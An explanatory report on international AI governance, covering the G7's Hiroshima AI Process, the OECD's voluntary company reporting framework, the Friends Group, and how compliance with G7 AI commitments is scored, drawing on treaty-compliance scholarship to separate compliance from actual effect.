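# AI summits and small-group AI agreements: who takes part, what they produce and whether governments act on them

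## What these groups are and how to tell whether they change behaviour

AI summits and small-group AI agreements are meetings of some of the world's governments on advanced artificial intelligence, and the written promises those meetings produce. The first date from 2018, and most from 2023 or later. Almost none of the texts create legal duties, and most leave out a large part of the world's nearly 200 states. Whether they change what governments and companies do is disputed and hard to settle, because a government that keeps a promise might have done the same thing without it.

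The Group of Seven (G7) is the oldest of these formats. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. The members take turns as chair, and the chair hosts the leaders once a year. France hosted the first meeting in 1975, at the château of Rambouillet. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2007), the idea was to keep the group small enough to fit in the château's library, but this soon proved impossible. The leaders' first text on AI, the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), contains twelve commitments.

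The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies, including all the G7 states. It has a treaty and a permanent staff, who collect statistics, compare national policies and draft standards. Its members adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Its staff also run the questionnaire through which companies report how they apply the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, a job the G7 has no office of its own to do.

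The AI summits are newer and looser. A host government picks the theme and the guests, who include company heads and researchers as well as ministers. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The gaps between summits have grown, from about six months between the first two to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected a summit every six to twelve months to coordinate government tests of new frontier models. The Swiss hosts of the Geneva summit have chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and expect to spend about six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

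The main dates are these:

- 9 June 2018: G7 leaders adopt their first AI commitments at Charlevoix, Canada.
- May 2019: OECD members adopt their AI principles.
- February 2023: the Netherlands hosts the first summit on military AI, a separate series, in The Hague.
- May 2023: the G7 starts the Hiroshima AI Process, and in October publishes its code of conduct.
- 1–2 November 2023: AI summit at Bletchley Park.
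- 21–22 May 2024: AI summit in Seoul.
- November 2024: a network of state AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, holds its first meeting in San Francisco.
- 10–11 February 2025: AI summit in Paris.
- February 2026: AI summit in New Delhi.
- July 2026: the United Nations holds its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, with people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.
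- 21–22 June 2027: date set for the AI summit in Geneva.

### The case for small groups and the case against

Minilateral cooperation involves a small, chosen group of states. Plurilateral cooperation is open to a larger group of states that may choose to join, but still not to all states. The AI summits mix the two, because the host chooses whom to invite but each guest decides whether to endorse the closing text. Endorsing means putting a government's or company's name to a non-binding text. This report avoids the more common word, "sign", because it suggests a treaty.

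According to *New Multilateralism* (2021), the political economist Miles Kahler coined "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím later made it popular. In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, Naím argued that no large group of countries had reached a major accord on a pressing problem for over a decade, so governments should stop trying to get everybody to agree. Instead, they should gather "the smallest possible number of countries needed" to make the largest difference to a given problem. He put that number at about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gases, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. Naím expected excluded countries to call this undemocratic, and answered that a small group can strike the deal first and then open it to any country willing to accept the rules, which should turn a minilateral deal into a plurilateral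 one.

The rule is demanding because it selects countries by their share of the problem, whether or not they have a similar outlook. Belfield reckoned that governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, which would suit a small group. But some of the leading developers are Chinese and China is not in the G7, so the G7 is small without being the group that Naím's argument supports. Even the right membership doesn't guarantee a result. Naím had named the G20, a group of large rich and poor economies, as the place for a trade deal, but by 2013 was calling it "a Sad Sign of Our Uncooperative World" in a piece listed in Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013).

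The objection that small-group agreements are unfair, because they affect people whose governments had no say in them, is older than AI. Carnegie Council gives the defenders' reply that on a subject as grave as climate change, an undemocratic deal is better than no deal. This reply has some force, but only if the small group produces a deal that works, so it cannot be assessed without first asking whether such deals change behaviour. It also leaves out legal standing. When Naím's essay appeared, Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that the debate had almost entirely ignored "normativity and legality". Twenty governments cannot legally bind the rest of the world, and most AI texts are not binding even on the governments that agree to them.

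Soft law, in its plain sense, means written commitments that create expectations but no legal duty. Scholars disagree about the term, and many prefer a sliding scale. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt one proposed by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international cooperation. It rates an agreement by whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party the power to interpret and apply it. Law is hard when it scores high on all three, and gets softer as any score falls. Even a binding treaty is soft in this sense if it is so vague that each party may do as it likes. Most AI declarations score low on all three.

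Abbott and Snidal argue that a government that wants results may still choose a soft agreement because hard ones take a lot of work to make, especially when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically charged or ratification at home looks doubtful. Soft texts are quicker to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and are easier to revise as people learn. Companies can also take part directly, which matters for AI because they build most of the systems. But soft promises are less credible. Breaking a binding promise damages a state's reputation and can bring sanctions, while all parties know from the start that dropping a soft one has milder consequences.

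Defenders of soft law also make a much more contestable claim, that states will promise more when they need not fear enforcement. Even if this is true, it may not lead them to do more.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance is conduct that matches the terms of a text, whatever the reason for it. Effect is a change in conduct that would not have happened without the text or the meeting. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who says that compliance "draws no causal linkage between a legal rule and behavior", whereas calling a rule effective means that it caused something. Compliance and effect are both different from solving the problem. Chayes and Chayes (1993) mention in *On Compliance* that the parties to the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

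An invented example shows how much compliance with an agreement can differ from its effect. Five governments attend a summit, and each has already passed a budget for testing AI models two years from now. They endorse a spending target for that year, which is at least 10 million dollars each in one version of the example and 30 million in the other.

| Government | Budget passed before the summit (millions) | Spent, if the text asks for 10 | Spent, if the text asks for 30 |
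|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 28 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| E | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 151 |
| Compliance | – | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Effect | – | 0 | 51 |

Everybody complies with the modest text, but nothing changes as a result. Three of the five participants default on the demanding text, yet it still leads to $51 million of testing that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Scoring the two texts by promises kept would therefore rank the modest one higher, even though only the demanding one changed behaviour.

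A government complies if the amount it spends, *a*, is at least the sum in the text, *t*, which anyone with the published accounts can check. The text's effect is *a* − *c*, where *c* is what the government would have spent without the text, and nobody ever observes *c*. The example assumes that the earlier budgets equal *c*, which is doubtful in practice. If A's finance ministry found its 10 million because a summit was coming and the minister wanted something to announce, the meeting had an effect before anyone agreed the text.

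Treaty scholars disagree about how far compliance is evidence that a treaty changes behaviour. Chayes and Chayes propose, as a working assumption, that states tend to comply. They think nobody could measure how often states do, because there is no clear way to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for their assumption. First, weighing the pros and cons every time takes a lot of resources, so officials follow the rule already in place. Second, states shape treaties to suit their interests before they join, and often revise their view of those interests during years of negotiation. Third, governments recognise a duty to obey treaties.

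Chayes and Chayes argue that governments rarely break agreements on purpose. Most lapses come from ambiguous wording or a lack of capacity, as when a government promises to cut emissions from millions of cars and power plants but has no regulator able to do it. A third cause is the time that social and economic change takes. They recommend help and openness more than punishment. They recognise that compliance and effectiveness differ, but think that compliance, handled with care, may be "a fair first approximation surrogate for effectiveness".

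Not all of this applies to AI summits. Bureaucratic habit may lead governments to follow a declaration much as it leads them to follow a treaty. But the duty to obey treaties does not cover declarations, and a summit held every year or so leaves little time for the slow negotiation in which, on this account, governments work out what they want.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is generally high but denies that this is encouraging. It offers the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in a rival one that made no such cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that orchestras that rehearse less choose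 easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom put much work into one they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they chose treaties that were easy to comply with.

The board member failed to control for difficulty. The equivalent for a treaty is its "depth", meaning how far it obliges states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In the example above, the modest text has a depth of zero and the demanding one has a depth of 63 million dollars, the sum of the gaps between 30 million and each smaller budget. Downs and colleagues give a real example in the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, which is usually cited as a success. They point out that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and they cite research finding that the reductions written into the protocol were ones polluters were already prepared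 to make.

They also model why deep agreements need enforcement. Two states each have tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Each does better in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and as the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the other state will suspend the deal for a while. With their illustrative numbers, a threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If AI promises resemble this game, a soft text with no penalty can sustain only shallow ones. Signatories would then often break ambitious promises in soft texts, and would comply very well only with texts that required little.

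Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if situations like the tariff case are rare, and some cooperation on AI has a different structure. If two state institutes agree on a common method for testing models, both gain by using it and neither gains by cheating. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model while its rivals release theirs is much closer to the tariff case. The same declaration may contain both kinds of promise, and a good record of keeping the first kind is no evidence that the second will be kept.

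Downs and colleagues also favour small groups because leaving out the states most likely to defect lets the rest set and enforce a higher standard. They say they do not know whether states must choose between deep agreements and broad ones. However, if a small group admits only willing states, it will have a good compliance record partly because its members needed the least persuading.

### Four questions for every case

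*Can compliance be checked?* Much of the Charlevoix text contains no checkable commitment. Its leaders promised to "facilitate multistakeholder dialogue", and it is hard to say what would count as failure. They also promised to ensure that AI respects "applicable frameworks" for privacy, which largely repeats existing legal duties. Oil tankers show what a checkable rule can do. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. Then they required separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit both the penalty and the visibility, and they are surely right that the two worked together.

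*Did the governments or companies do what they promised?* This is compliance, and it can be partial. A missed deadline should not count the same as an abandoned promise, and a government that lacked the staff to act differs from one that changed its mind.

*Did they do it because of the text?* Nobody can observe *c*, what a party would have done without the text, so one has to estimate it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the state of affairs when the parties made the agreement or the trend before it, and call both crude. Both are even cruder for AI, because budgets, products and laws change within months and the trend is steep. Other useful evidence includes plans that the government or company had already published, the conduct of similar ones that did not endorse the text, and signs that officials dropped or altered a plan after the meeting. A minister's statement that a law "delivers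 on" a summit promise is weak evidence, because ministers have good reason to say this about laws that were already under way.

*Did it last once it became hard to keep?* Seeing a promise kept when that is easy tells us very little about the promise's effect. We learn more when keeping it gets harder, such as when a rival releases a stronger model, a new government takes office or the budget shrinks. If the conduct continues, the text may have mattered, though by then habit or domestic law may be sustaining the conduct. If it stops, Chayes and Chayes would first ask whether the endorser was still able to comply, while Downs and colleagues would first ask what it gained by stopping.

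## The Hiroshima AI Process: a code of conduct and voluntary company reports

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) was spreading quickly. The main texts took seven months to complete. On 30 October the leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year (G7, 2023).

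The G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 1 December sets out a framework with four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation. The code has the same headings as the original 11 principles, with more detailed guidance under each. The ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. They also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether companies follow the code, and to publish a list of the organisations that commit to it.

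The G7 kept its monitoring promise. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers meeting in Trento committed to build a monitoring mechanism with the OECD's help. A task force of 17 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, contributed to a draft questionnaire. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part in a trial between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The G7 agreed on the final version that December and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates*.

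This part of the process had an effect, since the G7 wrote the code and then asked for a questionnaire about it, which the OECD probably would not have written otherwise. It is much harder to tell whether companies behaved differently as a result.

### Which actions a company could breach

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" for use while governments work out more lasting rules. Some paragraphs contain the words "organizations commit", but this commitment applies only to organisations that choose to endorse the code, and no court or official is responsible for ruling on what it means. It therefore matters how precise each of the 11 actions is and whether anyone outside the company could see a breach.

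Action 3, on public reporting, comes closest to a rule that a company could visibly break. Developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases" of advanced systems. If a company that had endorsed the code released a new flagship model and published nothing about it, anyone could point this out. Other cases are arguable, because the code does not define a significant release and lists details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) only as examples of what a report should include. A company could publish a two-page report without red-teaming results and argue that it had complied.

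Action 6, on security, is more exact in places, but hardly anyone can check whether a company follows it. Developers should keep their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) in a secure environment with limited access. They should also run a programme to detect insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This provides a benchmark by tying the standard to something the company already does, but an outsider would need access to the company's internal security practices to make the comparison. Even a theft of weights would not prove that the company had failed to follow Action 6, since good security sometimes fails.

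Under Action 7, developers should mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, "where technically feasible". An outsider can test this by generating an image and checking whether it carries a mark that identifies the service or model that made it. If there is no mark, the company can answer that marking was not feasible or not appropriate, and again nobody has the job of deciding whether that is true. Developers should also "endeavor" to build tools that let users check whether content came from the company's system, so a company that tried and gave up would still have followed the code.

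Some of the other actions are even vaguer. Under action 9, developers should prioritise AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges", such as the climate crisis, health and education, and almost any large company can point to a project of that kind. It is easier to check whether an oil tanker has separate ballast tanks than whether a company has followed any of the 11 actions.

The code also seems to have required little that was new from the companies most likely to endorse it. In October 2023 the start-up Inflection AI published *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which praised the code for building on promises that companies had made at the White House that July. On this account, the code was valuable because it extended American promises to other countries. That may be worth something, but it does not make the code deep in Downs and colleagues' sense.

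### How a company reports

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered risk evaluation, security, transparency about AI systems, internal governance, content marking, safety research, and work for "human and global interests". Organisations answered in their own words with no page limit, and chose whether to write about one model or the whole company.

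To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group with close ties to the OECD), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. It must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and repeat the exercise at least every 12 months. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance", a rule the OECD applied to the first version and kept in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report could therefore pass these checks even if it falsely claimed that independent experts test all the company's models.

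The OECD publishes each report in full. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire are also listed, with their names and logos, under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD warns that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or systems, or certify that it complies with the code.

The only sanction is removal from the listing. The OECD may delist an organisation for reporting late, ignoring a request for more information, giving inaccurate answers, or acting inconsistently with its own report. The last ground is quite strong on paper, because it would penalise an organisation for not doing what it said it did. But OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so enforcement depends on a journalist, a rival or an employee exposing the mismatch.

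Late reports should be much easier to police, because this only requires checking dates. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations in the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than 12 months without publishing a new report. The OECD's public list still included their old reports without marking them as lapsed.

### What the first round of reports showed

The first 19 reports came out by the end of April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written by Perset and Fialho Esposito for the OECD, summarised the first 20 in September 2025. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the larger technology firms wrote more about risks to society as a whole and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds of ability at which they add safeguards.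 Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about each model, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* had noted earlier that openness about training data was uneven.

Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, which is the easy part of action 7. The OECD (2025) reported that the use of watermarks and similar tools remained limited beyond some large firms. Action 7 calls for these tools only "where technically feasible", so nobody can say whether organisations without them were in breach.

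The OECD also concluded that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception". Reports from twenty volunteers cannot show this, because several already published a good deal about their models, nobody measured what any of them disclosed before, and the sample excludes the many companies that did not take part. The OECD also runs the scheme, so it has an interest in the scheme's success.

Three researchers at Japanese universities interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations to submit one (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*). Seven of the 11 organisations were Japanese and four were American. Some interviewees wrote for international bodies, from which they wanted recognition, and some for regulators at home, whom they hoped to influence. Others wrote for business customers who needed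 to judge a supplier, or for the general public. Many also valued the exercise because people in different departments had to meet and agree on the answers.

Participants in the OECD's analysis also reported this last benefit, mentioning clearer roles and better communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. It is probably the best evidence that the reporting scheme changed anything inside companies. The people who reported it had some reason to speak well of a project on which they had spent weeks, and nobody checked their accounts. Still, the claim is slightly awkward to make about one's employer, since it implies that roles were unclear before. The benefit is also modest. Better-informed departments may manage risks better, but none of the studies followed a company for long enough to find out.

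Other interviewees said they had completed the questionnaire mainly by rearranging information that was already public. They said this helped readers find the information in one place but did not change how their companies built or tested their systems.

Many organisations found the questions hard to interpret. They did not know how much detail to give, or whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, and companies that both develop and use AI were unsure which role to write about. One report was about 10 pages long and another about 60. In November 2025, Ema and colleagues published a handbook with a worksheet to help organisations through the process.

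The widest study so far is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in January 2026 with the Center for Democracy & Technology. The researchers read the 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the scheme, used it or watched it from outside. Unlike the Tokyo team, they sought out organisations that had not reported. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers come from people already interested in AI governance. Even among these respondents, about half knew of the scheme but not in any detail.

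The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with information about particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Linked pages can change after a report comes out, so later readers may be unable to tell what the company originally disclosed.

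The reports were even weaker on verification. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave error rates or test scores that would let a reader judge them. Many of the questions were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", which made it easy to answer yes and describe a policy. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the best-known model developers, which had the most staff to answer in detail, gave vague answers and pointed to policy documents they had already published.

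Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud division by the time the study was published. The study discloses these ties, and its criticism of large developers suggests that the ties did not soften it much.

Researchers disagree about how far to compare the companies' reports. When the Tokyo team showed a sample ranking at a meeting in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. The argument against ranking is that a company that admits a weakness scores lower than one that keeps quiet, so both learn to write for the score. Ema and colleagues accepted this argument and proposed treating a report as a "credit for transparency efforts", leaving audits to other schemes. Bogen and colleagues worry that if readers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company gains little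 reputation by reporting and has less reason to take part.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different companies. Comparison rewards companies with strong practices and exposes those with weak ones, which can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. The G7 and the OECD have so far preferred to keep them in. This is roughly the choice between broad and deep agreements that Downs and colleagues described for treaties. One drawback of choosing breadth is that readers can learn little from the reports about who is actually following the code.

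Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force reported in the first round. Some of the others had little reason to, such as the nonprofit SaferAI, which works on risk management. But Meta and Mistral AI, which develop the kind of model the code covers, did not report either.

### Version 2.0 and the companies still missing

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It is simpler and more structured, and has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers, so organisations can focus on the questions that fit their role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. These changes address many of the complaints about confusing questions and should make reports easier to compare. The OECD still does not review or verify what organisations write.

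At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, 35 in total. Only 20 of the 55 names on the pledge list match an organisation that had reported by 30 November. Google also appears to have pledged and reported, which would bring the count to 21 of 56. Most of the other reports came from organisations that had not pledged, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

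Past reporting was a better predictor of new reports than the pledge was. Leaving Google aside, 15 of the organisations that pledged had reported in the first round, and 10 of those reported again. Of the 40 that pledged without having reported before, only 10 had submitted a report. Five of the nine first-round organisations that did not pledge also reported again. These numbers are small. The pledge had no deadline, so the organisations that have not reported have not strictly broken it. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September only if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

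Among well-known model developers the record looks like this:

| Developer | On the task force | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Apparently |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | Yes |
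| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |

Meta helped to shape the questionnaire, so it almost certainly knew about the process, but it has not submitted a report. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not reported either, and probably could not, since China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI.

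Five of these nine developers reported in 2025, and five have reported under version 2.0. Cohere has joined, and Amazon has not yet reported again. Meta has not reported in either round. The growth from 25 reports to 35 has therefore come from other organisations. The new names include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and the freelance marketplace Malt. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, has now reported twice. The OECD wanted to attract smaller organisations and has succeeded. But the G7 wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and we cannot learn whether those developers follow it from more reports by companies that use other people's models.

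The list of new reporters offers slight evidence that the G7 format itself can change what companies do. No French organisation reported in the first round. In 2026, with France chairing the G7 and the launch held in Paris, 10 of the 35 reports were French. The simpler questionnaire cannot fully explain the increase, because it was also available in the United Kingdom and Italy, where nobody has reported in either round, and in Germany, which produced only one report under the new version. The most likely explanation is that French officials and business groups recruited participants. Chairing the G7 doesn't always have this effect, though. Italy was chair when the G7 developed the questionnaire, and two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, sat on the task force, yet neither has reported. France's term as chair also seems to have changed how many companies report, which doesn't show that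 they handle risk differently.

### The Friends Group and what joining involves

The G7 has also sought support from other governments. In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at the OECD in Paris, with 49 countries and regions. In GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the process a rather incremental attempt at global regulation and a sign that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI. By March 2026 the Friends Group had grown to 66 members, counting the European Union, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A small group of governments started the process and a larger group now supports it, which is close to what Naím recommended, except that the Friends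 Group has hardly any rules for newcomers to accept.

*Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Member governments have no duty to pass a law, fund anything, send in reports, persuade their companies to use the questionnaire or even attend meetings. Of the 66 members, 34 attended the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, nine of them represented by a minister. No government is known to have broken the terms of membership, but we can't conclude anything from that because the terms would be difficult to break.

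Companies and international bodies can join a parallel Partners Community, which had 38 members in March 2026. It is meant to help Friends Group governments apply the process and to encourage developers in their countries to report. But Bogen and colleagues found 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, whose governments could support the code but whose companies could not report on how they applied it, because they did not meet the OECD's eligibility rules. They thought the position was unclear for three of the 13, the EU members Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the scheme to every Friends Group country.

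The Tokyo meeting ended with an Action Plan for 2026, which members will carry out "on a voluntary basis". Each item in the plan has a named lead, mostly companies and international organisations (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The only governments that lead any items are Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt, and the other 60 or so members have no task of their own.

Many entries describe things the organisation was already doing. Anthropic lists maintaining a website with documents about its models and publishing its safety policy. Autodesk, a design software company, lists the more than 40 "transparency cards" it has already published, and the telecoms company KDDI lists an AI security website it has already set up. These promises had already been met when the group adopted the plan, so an end-of-year review would count them as kept.

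Other entries are new and would be easy to check. SaferAI proposed a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modelling large-scale risks, and Adobe proposed a seminar in the second half on labelling AI content. Thailand planned a workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit and gather views from Southeast Asia. Singapore offered to work with Japan to compare the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, so that companies could see where the two overlap.

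Singapore's project may be the most useful of these. It would save companies effort, and it suits a group that can't enforce its agreements because neither government would gain by cheating. For the harder parts of the code, such as outside testing before release, the Action Plan includes seminars and shared advice, but no government has promised the others that its companies will comply.

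## G7 leaders' AI commitments and how compliance with them is scored

The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code for companies, but its leaders also make commitments about what their own governments will do, and outsiders score some of these. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has reported every year since 1996 on how well members complied with their summit commitments. Politicians use the results. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said that the G7 had a compliance rate of about 80 per cent and that Germany, with 87, "comes off pretty well" (quoted in Byrd 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*).

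*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) puts average compliance with G7 AI commitments since 2018 at 92 per cent, compared with an all-time average of 78 per cent across all subjects. Kirton concludes that G7 governments "then do back home" what their leaders promise at summits. He directs the research group and wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon's cloud division helped to organise.

The scores measure only compliance with the commitments, not their effect, and the standard for compliance is lower than a reader might assume from the figure of 92 per cent.

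### How a promise becomes a percentage

Analysts first list the commitments in everything the leaders publish at a summit. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* describes these as "future-oriented, politically binding, collective commitments". The analysts divide the text finely, counting 23 commitments in the twelve points of the Charlevoix statement on AI. Three come from one line about involving women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in developing AI.

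The group then chooses about 20 "priority commitments" to follow. It chose 20 of 653 after the 2023 summit, according to Hazra and Bisagni (2024), in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*. A year later it chose 20 of 469, according to Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. For each one, analysts set out what would count as compliance and search government websites and news reports for actions taken from the day after the summit. They give each of the eight members, meaning the seven states and the European Union, one of three scores:

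- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for doing nothing, doing too little or acting against the commitment.

One of the commitments from the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada, was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs for SMEs", or small and medium-sized enterprises. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The calculation is:

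average = (6 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 8 = +0.75

percentage = (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 87.5, rounded to 88

The score of 88 per cent means that six of the eight members complied, not seven, because the conversion turns a 0, given for work started but not finished, into 50 per cent. If all eight governments had started work and none had finished, the published figure would be 50 per cent. Scores also tend to rise over the year as analysts add more actions to their list. The figure for small firms was 75 per cent in the interim report, which covered the period up to December 2025.

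The group has reasonable grounds for working this way. Checking all 653 commitments from 2023 for eight members would have meant giving more than 5,000 scores, and the report on just 20 commitments runs to 740 pages. The group says its selection reflects the breadth and focus of each summit's agenda. Readers can check the evidence because it comes from public sources, and the group invites corrections and will change a score if new evidence emerges. It says it receives no direct funding for the reports and keeps them separate from its sponsored conferences. Its stated aims are to make the G7 more transparent and to provide data for analysing its impact. The reports serve the first aim well, since few people would otherwise compile hundreds of pages on what governments did after a summit, but the G7's impact is much harder to determine from the same data.

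### Seven scores for more than 100 commitments

Kirton's list gives the number of AI commitments at each summit and the scores up to 2023. The 2024 and 2025 scores come from the group's later reports. The 2020 and 2022 summits produced no AI commitments.

| Summit | AI commitments | What the scored commitment was about | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Promoting training and reskilling programmes | 75% |
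| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Continuing to explore ways to share AI research | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Aiming to rally partners around "human centric" AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | Telling ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Working to ensure AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 or 48 | Sustaining investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
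| Kananaskis 2025 | (as above) | Adopting AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

Kirton's summary table lists 70 AI commitments for 2025, but according to a note this total includes commitments on quantum technology. The leaders' statement on AI contains 47 of them, a separate statement on quantum contains 21, and the chair's summary contains one on each subject. Scott puts AI's share of the 70 at just over 67 per cent, which also works out at 47.

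These counts are a poor guide to how much the leaders promised. The 2024 list counts the launch of an action plan on AI at work twice, because the leaders mentioned it in two places. The 2025 list includes the sentence "We recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights in enabling these efforts", which does not commit governments to any specific action. A longer communiqué will usually produce a higher count, whether or not governments have agreed to do more.

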